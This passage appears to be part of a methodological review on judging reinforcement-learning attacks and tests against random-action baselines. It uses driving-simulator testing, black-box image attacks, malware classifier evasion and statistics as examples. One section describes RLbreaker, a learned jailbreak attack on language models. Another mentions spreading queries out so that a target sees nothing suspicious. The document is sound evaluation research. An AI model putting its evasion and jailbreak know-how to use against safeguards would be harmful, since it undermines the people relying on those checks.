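The counts for individual requirements suggest that the collision detector caused the difference. Without sensor detection, the random agent had no recorded collisions with the front vehicle on any route. With it, the agent averaged 1.50, 9.20 and 0.45 per run, close to MORLOT's 1.40, 9.60 and 0.60. Reaching the destination in time does not depend on collision detection, and on that requirement the random agent scored almost the same with and without sensor detection. Random search had therefore been causing crashes that went unrecorded, and MORLOT's apparent advantage in controlling the front vehicle was due to a recording error.

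Giamattei and colleagues also examined why MORLOT had learned so little. Its code describes a state by joining 19 numbers into a string, so two nearly identical traffic scenes count as different states. The table grew almost as fast as the number of actions taken, so MORLOT rarely saw a state twice and could seldom reuse what it had learned. After breaking the easier requirements, it also tended to waste time pursuing a collision with a fixed object, because getting near one earned a high reward, but this goal was unreachable and none of the methods ever achieved it.

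### A deep agent that did beat random

In the second half of the study, Giamattei and colleagues replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action and can treat similar scenes similarly. They also gave the agent one requirement at a time. They began with collisions with the front vehicle and compared the DQN with single-requirement Q-learning and the random agent with sensor detection. Each method again had 20 four-hour runs per route.

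On the straight and right-turn routes, the DQN caused on average about twice as many collisions as Q-learning or random actions. On the straight route, its first collision came about an hour sooner. On the left-turn route, it did worse than both. Q-learning was again indistinguishable from random on all three routes, so focusing on a single requirement was not enough to make it outperform random actions.

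The 2024 preprint by Giamattei and colleagues covers only vehicle collisions, and the journal version adds two more requirements. The table compares the DQN with the random agent on all three. A p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

| Requirement | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the front vehicle | DQN better (p = 0.004) | random better (p = 0.002) | DQN better (p = 0.003) |
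| Stay in lane | no significant difference (p = 0.32) | no significant difference (p = 0.69) | no significant difference (p = 0.16) |
| Avoid pedestrians | random better (p = 0.005) | DQN ahead, not quite significant (p = 0.051) | random better (p = 0.02) |

The DQN was significantly better in two of the nine comparisons and significantly worse in three, so the abstract's claim that the new agent outperforms random search is too broad.

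The DQN tended to do best on the tasks that were hardest for random search. Random search averaged about one vehicle collision per run on the straight route, fewer than one on the right turn and eleven on the left turn. For pedestrians, random search did worst on the left turn, the only route where the DQN outperformed it. Nine comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because random search leaves more room for improvement on hard tasks.

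The left turn also shows how random actions can succeed by accident. Only four of the 17 actions affect the front vehicle, and random choices often cancel out, such as a small left turn followed by a small right turn, so the vehicle goes nearly straight. On this route, going straight takes it into an obstacle at the start of the bend, where it stops partly in the target's lane and the target hits it. The DQN earned a reward at every step for getting close to the target, so it learned to steer towards the target, which seldom caused a crash on this turn.

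The two halves of the study show that a fair random arm can both expose a false gain and confirm a real one. If Giamattei and colleagues had kept the faulty detector, the random agent would have recorded no vehicle collisions on any route, so the DQN's two wins would have looked larger and its loss on the left turn would have looked like a third win.

### Random arms in other driving tests

Some later driving research has kept a random baseline. The February 2025 version of *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested Interfuser, another driving system, in CARLA. Each of 36 actions places a new vehicle or pedestrian near the target. One learner combined two goals, causing a collision and preventing the target from finishing its route, into a single reward with equal weights. The other kept the goals separate and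 varied their weights during training. Wu and colleagues trained both for 1,200 episodes, then froze them for testing. The random agent chose from the same 36 actions. The table shows collisions per 100 test episodes.

| Road | Random | Single-reward learner | Two-goal learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

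The two-goal learner was significantly better than random on roads 1, 2 and 4, and did not differ significantly from random on the other three. The single-reward learner never caused a collision. Without the random arm, that result could have been mistaken for evidence that Interfuser was very safe.

The same learner had a large policy gain on its other goal, keeping the target from finishing the route. On road 4 it did this in 99 of 100 episodes, compared with 30 for random actions. It had apparently learned to obstruct the target without hitting it, so its policy gain on that road was 69 points when success meant keeping the target from finishing and −5 when it meant hitting the target. In a later version of the paper, the two kinds of learner are comparably effective in many cases, so the zeros may be specific to the first set-up.

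The paper's success check is also inconsistent. By the paper's definition, every collision is also a failure to complete the route, so every collision should break both requirements. On road 1, however, the paper counts only 17 of the two-goal learner's 25 collisions, and only one of the random agent's three, as breaking both. The collision counts may well be correct, but the code evidently differs from the written definition, and this affects both arms.

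Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of test inputs in search of failures. The system under test had learned by reinforcement, while most of the fuzzers used other methods. The researchers write that earlier studies often omitted random testing. In five 12-hour runs in CARLA, random testing found an average of 157 distinct crashes. Two fuzzers found fewer (77 and 140) and three found more (188, 195 and 291). The best fuzzer's result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation equal to 55% of its mean.

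That ranking depends on what counts as a distinct crash. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if they had different starting conditions or paths. When they grouped crashes by similar behaviour, the best fuzzer's 291 crashes fell into about two groups, and random testing's 157 fell into about six.

Methods given equal running time can also make very different numbers of attempts. In a simpler experiment with a walking robot, random testing found 8,026 crashes in 444,764 tests, while a fuzzer called QDFuzz found 7,330 in 131,919. Random testing ran more tests because it spends no time deciding what to try next, but QDFuzz found about three times as many crashes per test.

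The widest gap between a trained policy and random actions comes from a small pilot in simulation. In *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026), a DQN policy reached at least one state that qualified for independent review in 99.83% of episodes, compared with 5.17% for random sampling. Both had the same evaluation budget, and the success check was separate from the reward. The paper calls the evidence preliminary. A difference of almost 95 percentage points over five seeds is far too large to be luck, so the main explanation left to rule out is that the two arms differed in something besides how actions were chosen.

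Some measures favour random agents by design. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compares several kinds of simulated road user, including random and Q-learning agents, by how much of the available action range they use. The random agents score highest because they choose at random. Coverage is useful for judging how varied a set of tests is, but it can't replace success rate when calculating a policy gain.

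### Checklist for a reviewer

- Compare the two arms' configuration files. They should differ only in the policy, and any other difference needs a reason.
- Match the item identifiers and first states across the arms, and look for test items in the training log.
- Compare the number of episodes, the longest failed episode and the reasons episodes ended.
- Run both arms' success checks on the same saved episodes. They should agree on every one. This test would have exposed the fault in the MORLOT comparison.
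- Ask for successes by type, before and after the validity check. Investigate any type that the learned policy often achieves and the random agent never does.
- List everything the learned arm loads at the start, and ask whether the random agent could have used it too.
- Look at which actions the learned policy chose in similar states. If its choices look random but it still has a large policy gain, suspect a mismatch.

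## Counting queries, retries and training cost

Giving both arms the same budget makes the comparison fair, but the size of the budget still affects the measured policy gain. Random choice is more likely to succeed with every extra try, so with a generous budget it can match almost any policy.

### How the budget sets the gain

The earlier calculation for ten edits with a 4% chance each works for any chance p and any number of tries k, as long as the tries are independent:

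P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In this example, the action set has ten edits, and exactly one of them fools the target on any given photo. The successful edit varies from photo to photo. The table includes a random agent that picks it 10% of the time, a modest policy that picks it 30% of the time, and a perfect policy that always picks it.

| Tries allowed | Random agent | Modest policy | Perfect policy | Gain, modest | Gain, perfect |
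|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 100% | 20 points | 90 points |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 100% | 42 points | 59 points |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 100% | 32 points | 35 points |
| 50 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The perfect policy's gain over random actions falls from 90 points with one try to 35 with ten and 0.5 with fifty, although the policy and the target stay the same. The limit on tries therefore changes how much learning seems to contribute, from almost everything with one try to nothing with fifty.

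The modest policy's gain over the random agent is largest at five tries, because with one try both usually miss, and with fifty the random agent succeeds about as often. Lowering the limit on tries therefore increases an imperfect policy's apparent advantage only up to a point.

Some photos are easier to attack than others, which changes the random agent's success curve. Suppose two of the ten possible edits work on half the photos and none work on the other half. The average chance of success per try is 10%, but the random agent reaches only 45% after ten tries and levels off at 50%. Putting the average into the formula would predict 65% after ten tries and almost 100% after fifty. In the fruit example, edits also accumulate on the same photo, so later tries may be stronger than the first. It is safer to run the random agent up to the full limit than to calculate its success rate from single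 tries.

### Does random search of a grid take three times as long?

Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) also use the retry formula in arguing for learned attacks. *When LLM Meets DRL* presents their RLbreaker, an attack on language models in which a trained policy chooses how a helper model rewrites a message. They argue that guided search is more efficient than random search, and illustrate this in an appendix with a search for one target cell in an n × n grid.

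Their "guided" search visits the cells one by one, so it needs at most n² visits. Their random search guesses a cell each time and may guess the same cell again. For a 95% chance of finding the target it needs m guesses, where

1 − (1 − 1/n²)ᵐ = 0.95, so m ≈ −n² · ln(0.05) ≈ 3n²

They conclude that random search needs at least three times as many visits.

The algebra is right, but neither search uses any guidance. The "guided" search enumerates the cells in a fixed order, regardless of what it finds. The factor of three depends on requiring a 95% chance of finding the target. A 99% chance would take 4.6n² random guesses, and a 50% chance would take only 0.69n², fewer than the n² guesses the "guided" search needs in the worst case. The table compares the searches on equal terms for a 10 × 10 grid, with the target equally likely to be in any cell.

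| Search | Average visits | Visits for a 95% chance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 50.5 | 95 | 100 |
| Random, without repeats | 50.5 | 95 | 100 |
| Random, with repeats | 100 | 299 | no limit |

Random search without repeats does exactly as well as enumeration, so the whole difference comes from revisiting cells. An attacker can avoid repeats by keeping a list of visited cells, which takes no training.

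If each visit gave feedback on whether the target was higher or lower and further left or right, the searcher could halve the remaining rows and columns each time and would need at most four visits. A learned policy can reduce the number of queries in a similar way if the target model's responses carry such information. The grid example has no feedback and no learning, so it is not evidence about whether RLbreaker's policy beats random selection.

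### Plotting success against queries

Plotting each arm's success rate against the number of queries shows the results at every query budget, not just one. The vertical distance between the curves at a given budget is the policy gain.

Researchers can make the plot without extra runs by running both arms at the highest limit, recording the query at which each item first succeeded, and counting how many items had succeeded by each lower limit. This doesn't work for a policy that takes the number of remaining steps as input, because such a policy might act differently under a shorter limit.

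Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, plot such curves. Their attack, RIBA, makes small changes across a whole image and learns from the target's responses which changes work. They compare it with Square Attack, an established method that adds coloured squares at random and keeps the helpful ones. Against Inception-v3, an image classifier, the ranking depended on the query limit. Square Attack fooled more images at very low limits, but RIBA then overtook it on the harder images. At the full limit of 10,000 queries they were almost level, with 99.6% for Square Attack and 99.2% for RIBA.

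Averages and medians can also rank attacks differently. Against ViT-B/16, a classifier with a different architecture, RIBA had a lower median number of queries than Square Attack (79 versus 102) but a higher average (311 versus 204). A few hard images can dominate an average. On Inception-v3, the hardest 5% of images took Square Attack an average of 2,779 queries each, which works out to more than 60% of all the queries in its successful attacks.

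Query averages usually leave out failed attacks, so they also depend on the limit. In the ten-edit example, the random agent needs ten tries on average if it can continue until it succeeds. With a limit of ten tries, the average among its successes is 4.6. The attack looks more than twice as efficient only because the average now excludes photos that would have needed more than ten tries.

Queries spent on failed attacks can far outnumber those included in the reported average. Krone and colleagues also tested RIBA on a classifier trained to resist attacks. It succeeded on 18 of 100 images, with a reported average of 1,117 queries per success. The other 82 attacks each ran to the limit of 10,000, so the experiment used about 840,000 queries, or nearly 47,000 per success. This second figure, total queries divided by successes, is more useful, and researchers should report it for both the trained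 attack and the random-action baseline.

### What counts as a query

Some attacks query the target several times before each action. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes RLAB, which divides an image into small patches. At each step, RLAB measures how much distorting each patch would lower the target's confidence in the correct label. It ranks the patches by this effect, and a trained policy decides how many of the top-ranked ones to distort. The policy can also remove earlier distortions that had little effect.

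RLAB averaged 178 queries per image on ImageNet, with a limit of 3,500. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 12,544 patches of 2 × 2 pixels, so measuring each patch separately would exceed that limit in the first step. Unless one query can measure many patches, the published average must exclude these measurements and count roughly one query per step.

Sarkar and colleagues describe the measurements as inexpensive because a graphics processor can do them in parallel. That is reasonable for developers testing a model on their own hardware, but someone attacking a paid online service would pay for every image sent, however quickly the answers came back.

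RIBA can send several altered images to the target in one call. With batches of eight, the average number of calls fell from 107 to 24, but 24 calls carry 192 images. With batches of 64, it needed 13 calls, which carry 832 images. Batching saves money if the service charges per call but costs more if it charges per image.

A comparison between a learned policy and a random agent needs the same counting rule for both. If the learned policy requires extra queries to observe its state, they count toward its total, even if the random agent doesn't need them. Queries made by the executor count toward both totals.

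### Equal queries in the attack, or equal queries in total

Training a policy usually requires many queries before the first test item. There are two fair ways to handle these queries, each suited to a different question.

The first comparison gives both arms the same number of queries per item at attack time and ignores training. It shows whether the trained policy chooses better than chance, which is what the policy gain measures. It is also the practical comparison when the limit applies to each item, for example if a service blocks an upload after ten failed attempts, because a random agent could not use the queries it saved by not training.

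The second comparison gives both arms the same total number of queries. The random agent gets one extra try for each query the learned arm used in training, and these tries are spread over the test items. This shows whether an attacker who starts without a policy would do better to train one or to keep trying at random.

The comparison of total queries depends on the number of items. If training takes T queries and there are N items, the random agent gets T/N extra tries per item. The table applies this to the ten-edit example with 50,000 training queries. The learned policy gets up to ten tries per photo and, being perfect, always succeeds.

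| Comparison | Random tries per photo | Random success | Policy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at attack time | 10 | 65% | 35 points |
| Equal in total, 200 photos | 260 | 100% | 0 points |
| Equal in total, 5,000 photos | 20 | 88% | 12 points |
| Equal in total, 50,000 photos | 11 | 69% | 31 points |

Training the policy wastes queries if it is used on only 200 photos, but the training queries hardly matter if it is used on 50,000. The policy has learned to choose perfectly in both cases.

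Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Agents* that an attacker could spread the training queries over a long period or train against a substitute model. Either way, the target would receive few or no suspicious queries until the attack itself. A total count should still include queries to the substitute, but listing them separately lets readers decide whether they matter.

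### When training pays for itself

The total comparison leads to a break-even point. Suppose the random agent needs r queries per item, the learned policy needs l, and training takes T. Attacking N items costs N · r queries at random and T + N · l with the learned policy. The two are equal when

N = T / (r − l)

In the ten-edit example, the random agent needs ten queries on average and the perfect policy needs one. With 50,000 training queries, the perfect policy breaks even after 50,000 / (10 − 1), or about 5,600 photos. The modest policy, which needs 3.3 queries on average, breaks even after about 7,500. If the target were so weak that random edits worked after two queries on average, even the perfect policy would need 50,000 photos to break even. A policy that needs as many queries as the random agent never breaks even.

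Ma and Feng (2025), in *Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give the same formula for their attack, QTRL, without putting numbers into it. They define the training cost as computing cost, but QTRL's training also queries the target at every step, and those queries belong in T too. They trained a separate network for each class of image, so the training cost on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, covers ten networks.

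The formula assumes the two attacks succeed equally often. If they don't, r and l should be queries per success, including queries from failed attempts. The formula also assumes the target stays the same. If the owner updates the target and the policy stops working, the attacker has to train again.

Some queries may cost more than others. *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026) gives the example of a content moderation system, where some results trigger extra review or penalties. Suppose a failed attempt costs 20 times as much as a successful one. In the ten-edit example, the random agent makes nine failed attempts and one successful one per photo, for a total cost of 181, compared with 1 for the perfect policy. If half of the 50,000 training queries fail, training costs 525,000 and the break-even point falls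 from about 5,600 photos to 2,900. If they all fail, the break-even point remains about 5,600.

### Recent image attacks that learn to save queries

Four image attacks from 2025 and 2026 use reinforcement learning to reduce the number of queries. Only one was compared with a random policy over the same actions.

| Attack | Reported queries per success | Learning queries included | Random policy over the same actions |
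|---|---|---|---|
| RIBA | average 107 on CIFAR-10, 239 and 311 on ImageNet | yes | no |
| RLAB | average 178 on ImageNet, 60 on CIFAR-10 | no | no |
| QTRL | average 4.7 and 6.0 on CIFAR-10, about 13 on MNIST | no | no |
| Adversarial Agents | median 554 and 608 on CIFAR-10 | no | yes, apparently an untrained network |

The rows are not a ranking, because the attacks use different targets, make different kinds of changes and count queries differently.

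#### RIBA

RIBA starts learning afresh on every image, so its query count already includes all the learning. Comparisons by attack-time queries and by total queries are therefore the same, and there are no earlier training queries to offset. RIBA begins with five random perturbations and stores the target's responses. After each further query, it makes 40 updates to a small network that predicts how well a perturbation will work and 120 updates to the policy, using extra computation to get more out of each query.

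On CIFAR-10, RIBA needed 107 queries on average, Square Attack 147 and an older random method called SimBA 233. Square Attack and SimBA choose at random, but they make different changes from RIBA and keep the ones that help, so comparing RIBA with them can't show how much of its performance comes from its policy. The missing random-action baseline would be easy to run, because RIBA already draws five random perturbations and a random agent would continue drawing them up to the limit.

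The query count excludes queries used for tuning. Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on the CIFAR-10 classifier where it later had its clearest lead, and used the suggested settings for the other attacks. Removing the logarithm from RIBA's reward raised its average from 107 to 579 queries, far more than the 40-query difference between RIBA and Square Attack. Their tests of individual settings used 200 images and three random seeds, which takes about 64,000 queries per setting at 107 queries per image. An attacker could tune on a substitute model instead, but that would still take queries.

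#### RLAB and QTRL

In the ImageNet set-up, RLAB's policy chooses only how many patches to distort, from one to eight, and a smaller number to restore. The measurements have already ranked the patches, so an agent that picked these two numbers at random would still distort the most sensitive ones and might do nearly as well as the trained policy. Without a test of such an agent, the 178 queries could reflect the ranking more than the learning.

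QTRL compresses an image into a short list of numbers, changes one of them at each step and rebuilds the image. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 99%. Another table in the paper gives different averages for the same two classifiers, 4.65 and 4.25 queries instead of 4.70 and 6.03. Ma and Feng took the figures for competing attacks from earlier papers, so those attacks used different actions and may have been tested under different conditions.

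Such low counts could mean that the policy chooses very well or that almost any change works. Comparing the policy with a random agent would show which, but an agent that chose uniformly from QTRL's action list would waste a third of its steps. For each number in the compressed image, the list contains an increase, a decrease and a "no change" action, and all the "no change" actions are identical. A second run with only one of them would show how much the duplicates handicap the random agent.

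QTRL sends the target a rebuilt image, and rebuilding alone can change the image enough to cause a mistake. The no-attack control should therefore include images that have been compressed and rebuilt without any other change. Otherwise, the measured action-set gain will combine the effect of the edits with the damage from rebuilding.

#### Adversarial Agents

Domico and colleagues ran a random policy. Each action in their attack changes three of an image's 3,072 colour values by at most 0.01. One version, Max Loss, limits the total distortion and keeps a change only if it lowers the target's confidence in the correct label. The other, Min Norm, has no fixed limit but weighs the drop in confidence against the added distortion. They trained ten policies for each version, for 5,000 episodes each, and tested each on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

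| Version | Random success | Trained success | Policy gain | Random median queries | Trained median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Loss | 59.1% | 75.0% | 15.9 points | 1,001 | 554 |
| Min Norm | 60.7% | 86.6% | 25.9 points | 961 | 608 |

The trained policies succeeded more often and with fewer queries. They did about as well on images they had not seen in training, with success rates of 75% and 85%, so memorising the training images does not explain the gain.

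The high random success rates also make sense because the attack discards changes that don't help, whichever policy proposed them. Even random proposals therefore gradually move the image towards misclassification. This filter is part of the executor and contributes to the action-set gain. The "random" policies were apparently untrained networks, which may not necessarily choose every action with equal probability, so a uniform random agent might score somewhat differently.

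The paper does not give the total number of training queries, but it can be roughly estimated from other figures. Averaged over the two versions, the median fell from 1,279 queries in the first 100 training episodes to 831 in the last 100, a drop of 35% (the abstract gives 53.2%). At about 1,000 queries per episode, 5,000 episodes take around 5 million queries. Going by the medians, the trained policies save 447 and 353 queries per success, so they would need roughly 11,000 to 14,000 images to make up for the training queries, more than the 10,000 in CIFAR-10's entire test set. Using averages and including failed attacks would change the estimate.

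Training episodes in this method are themselves attacks, and most of them succeed, but the estimate counts all training queries as overhead. If the attacker wanted those 5,000 images misclassified anyway, the overhead is only the queries beyond what a random agent would have used on the same images. An untrained policy starts near the random agent's level and then improves, so the number of extra queries could be close to zero.

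Domico and colleagues make a similar comparison with Square Attack on a stream of 5,000 images. Square Attack succeeded on 69.1% of them, with a median of 784 queries. The learning attacks' success rate rose from 65.6% in the first 100 episodes to 82.2% in the last 100. By then they succeeded more often than Square Attack, but their median of 831 queries was still slightly higher.

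## Testing whether the learned policy beats the random one

If the learned policy succeeds slightly more often than the random one under equal conditions, it may have learned something useful or it may have been lucky. Chance affects which items are chosen, which actions the random agent draws, how the target behaves and how the training run turns out. Attacking more items does not reduce all of these sources of variation.

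### An early malware attack with a random arm

In 2018, Anderson and colleagues trained agents to alter malicious Windows files so that a classifier would label them benign. An agent could make up to ten changes to a file, chosen from a fixed list meant to leave the file working. The files came from four collections: a broad mix from the archive VirusShare, a set of ransomware, the virus Virut and the adware program BrowseFox. The researchers trained one agent per collection, allowing each up to 50,000 changes during training, and tested it on 200 files not used in training. A random agent picked up to ten changes per file at random from the same list.

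Files that the classifier missed before any change did not count, so the success rate without an attack is zero and the random agent's rate is the whole action-set gain. The paper gives only percentages, but these are enough to estimate the uncertainty. For success rates p₁ and p₂ on n files each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the difference is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

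and the 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The table treats each arm as 200 files, although the actual counts were slightly lower.

| Collection | Learned | Random | Policy gain (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusShare | 24% | 23% | 1 | 4.2 | −7.3 to 9.3 |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 3 | 3.1 | −3.0 to 9.0 |
| Virut | 10% | 9% | 1 | 2.9 | −4.7 to 6.7 |
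| BrowseFox | 19% | 18% | 1 | 3.9 | −6.6 to 8.6 |
| Average of the four | 16.25% | 14.75% | 1.5 | 1.8 | −2.0 to 5.0 |

All five intervals include zero. The learned agent was ahead on all four collections, but if the two agents were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of the same agent leading on all four. The paper also rounds its rates to whole percentages, so a reported gain of 1 point could be anything from 0 to 2 points.

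The training may still have helped, because the interval for the average gain extends to 5 points, a third of the random agent's success rate. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warn against treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect, and recommend reporting intervals instead of labelling results "significant" or "not significant". Here the interval makes a large average gain unlikely. On average, the random agent achieved 91% of the learned agents' success rate.

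The experiment was much too small to detect a gain of 1 point. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of files needed per arm to detect a true gain of δ is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Reliably distinguishing a 24% rate from a 23% rate takes about 28,000 files per arm. With 200 files per arm, the chance of detecting the gain is below 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A sample of that size can reliably detect a gain of about 13 points.

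#### Steps and commercial scanners

The learned agents sometimes needed fewer changes to succeed. On ransomware, the median successful attack took one change for the learned agents and 1.5 for the random agent. The medians were 4 and 5.5 for Virut, 1.5 and 2.5 for BrowseFox, and 2 for both arms on VirusShare. This suggests that the learned agents had come to prefer the stronger changes, and a limit below ten changes might have given them a larger lead. But the medians cover only successful attacks, between 18 and 48 files per arm, and the two arms may have succeeded on different files.

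Anderson and colleagues also submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a service that checked each file with 65 commercial scanners. The table shows how many scanners flagged the median file before and after the changes.

| Collection | Learned, before and after | Random, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VirusShare | 54 → 26 | 54 → 16 |
| Ransomware | 52.5 → 16.5 | 44.5 → 9.5 |
| Virut | 57 → 25 | 56.5 → 20 |
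| BrowseFox | 49 → 18 | 49 → 21 |

Random changes lowered detections by an average of 34 scanners, about the same as the 32 for the agents' choices. Anderson and colleagues found this surprising, but the agents had trained against one classifier and could not learn what works on the others. The ransomware medians differ by eight before any change, so the two arms probably used different files.

The comparison also depends on whether the modified files still work. Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the successful VirusShare files in a virtual machine, and only eight worked. If 20% of the learned agent's successes were broken but only 15% of the random agent's, the learned agent's 1-point gain would become a loss of about a third of a point, and ten files are far too few to rule that out.

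### Comparing the arms item by item

The calculation above assumes that the two arms attacked unrelated files. When they attack the same files, some will be easy for both and others impossible for both. A paired test removes this shared variation.

McNemar's test is the usual choice when each attempt either succeeds or fails. Suppose that in the fruit example, with success rates of 55% and 40% on 200 photos, only the learned policy succeeded on 45 photos and only the random agent succeeded on 15. The test leaves out the other 140 photos, on which both succeeded or both failed. If the two were equally good, each of the 60 remaining photos would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Sixty coin tosses would split 45 to 15 or more unevenly about once in 7,000 attempts, so p is about 0.0001.

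Pairing also narrows the interval for the gain. With f items won only by the learned policy and b won only by the random agent, the standard error is

SE = √[f + b − (f − b)²/n] / n

which is 3.7 points here, compared with 4.9 for the unpaired formula. The test works on small samples too. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, of which one method alone solved eight and the other alone solved one. The exact p-value for that split is 0.04.

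Pairing helps most when the arms rarely disagree. In the VirusShare comparison, two arms with unrelated results would disagree on 36% of the files, and detecting a 1-point gain would take the same 28,000 files as before. It would take about 7,800 files if they disagreed on 10%, and about 3,900 if they disagreed on 5%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same benefit for comparisons of language models and calls the reduction in variance "free" because it requires no extra runs. The tool *evalci* (2026) estimates the number of items needed and can account for difficulty shared by both arms.

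#### What the missing per-file results could have shown

The 2018 percentages are not enough to run McNemar's test, but they limit its possible results. On VirusShare, 24% and 23% of 200 files are 48 and 46 successes. At best, the learned agent succeeded on every file the random agent did, plus two more. Two coin tosses agree half the time, so p would be 0.5. The same holds for Virut and BrowseFox. For ransomware, the learned agent had 24 successes against 18. At best, it alone succeeded on six files and the random agent alone succeeded on none, which gives p = 0.03. If that split were seven to one, p would be 0.07.

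Over all 800 files, the learned agents had 12 more successes than the random agent. That lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the two arms had different outcomes on 30 files or fewer, which is unlikely. The action set had at least ten kinds of change, so a random agent making ten uniform draws would miss any given kind at least 35% of the time. Its success on a file that needs that change would therefore vary from run to run.

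#### Amounts

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares paired amounts, such as the query counts, step counts or scanner detections for the same file under each policy. Suppose six files have these differences in scanner detections, learned minus random: −10, −7, −5, −3, +2 and +1. The differences are ranked by size, ignoring sign, from 1 for the smallest to 6 for the largest. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 3, and those of the negative differences to 18. If the policies were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Of the 64 possible patterns of signs, ten give rank sums at least this lopsided in either direction, so p is 10/64, or about 0.16.

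The test doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed, so it suits attack data. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for attack success rates because the samples are small and contain many zeros.

Failed episodes complicate step counts. Leaving them out restricts the test to items on which both arms succeeded. Counting a failure as 11 steps, one more than the limit, keeps every item, but the choice of 11 affects the ranks. A sign test, which counts only how often each arm was faster, avoids this problem but loses some power.

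#### The data to keep

Both tests need one row per item, arm and run. Each row should contain the item's identifier, the seeds, whether the attack succeeded, whether the success was valid, the step and query at which it occurred, and any quantity being compared. The table is tiny for 200 files, and publishing it lets others run any of these tests.

Retries on the same case don't count as extra items because they tend to succeed or fail together, so ten attempts on each of 50 cases don't give 500 independent observations. *SIR* (2026) compares attacks on computer-using agents over the same 50 cases. It counts a case as a success if any attempt within the budget works, and enters each case into McNemar's test once.

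Related items cause a similar problem, because treating them as independent can make the standard error too small. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if all questions were independent. Several photos of the same apple, or near-copies of one malicious file, need the same correction. The 200 Virut files may therefore contain less information than 200 unrelated ones.

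### Separating the sources of variation

The tests above can show only that one trained policy beat one run of the random agent on a set of items. Whether the training method would produce another policy that beats the random agent depends on how results vary between training runs.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured several sources of variation separately. The experiment compared two small neural networks, one with memory and one without, that learned to find a ball in a grid world. Each network trained with the same 30 random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. All 60 trained networks then attempted the same 64 maps, and each repeated the test three times with new random draws. For a difference between two paired arms, the variance per training seed is

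V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × item)/N + σ²(noise)/(N · R)

where N is the number of items and R the number of times each policy attempts each item. The first term covers training runs that turn out better or worse overall, the second covers runs that suit some items better than others, and the third covers outcomes that change when the same policy tries the same item again. The average over S training seeds has variance V/S. More items or repeats shrink only the last two terms, so beyond some point only more training runs help.

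In that experiment, detecting a 10-point difference in final success required 11 paired seeds, and a 5-point difference required 43. Testing each network three times instead of once only reduced the 43 seeds to 36. But for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had learned the task, 76% of the variation came from the test itself, and repeating the test with the same networks changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. Repeating the test is therefore worthwhile for only some measures, and a small pilot can show which.

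#### Items

The choice of photos adds uncertainty if the claim concerns apple photos in general, but not if it concerns only the 200 photos in the test. Reveron-Fonseca needed 21 seeds to estimate the difference to within 5 points on the fixed maps, and 178 for a claim about new maps. Adding maps would have been more efficient than adding seeds.

#### The random agent's draws

The random agent needs no training, so where queries are cheap, researchers can run it many times on each item and record an average success rate instead of a single yes or no. Miller calculates the benefit of repetition for answers to test questions. If the questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third compared with one, and six reduce it by five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, because the remaining variance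 comes from the choice of questions.

#### Randomness in the target and executor

A language model or driving simulator may respond differently to the same input, unlike a fixed image classifier. Even when the target is fixed, results can vary if the executor chooses the details of an action at random. It did so for many of the changes in the 2018 malware attack, so the same sequence of actions could succeed once and fail the next time. The remedy is to repeat each item under both the learned and random policies and average each policy's results before pairing them.

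Shared seeds can remove some of this variation. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) compared two versions of an economic simulation on the same 22 seeds. Pairing the runs by seed gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change in wealth inequality. Treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The benefit depends on the correlation between the two versions' results. At a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces variance as much as doubling the number of runs. It has no effect on variance at zero correlation and increases it when the correlation is negative.

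The random agent has no training run, so it cannot share a training seed with the learned policy. The two arms can still share seeds for the executor and the target, provided these are separate from the policy's seed. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that a single seed for the whole program fails because one arm may use more random numbers than the other, after which the two arms face different random events.

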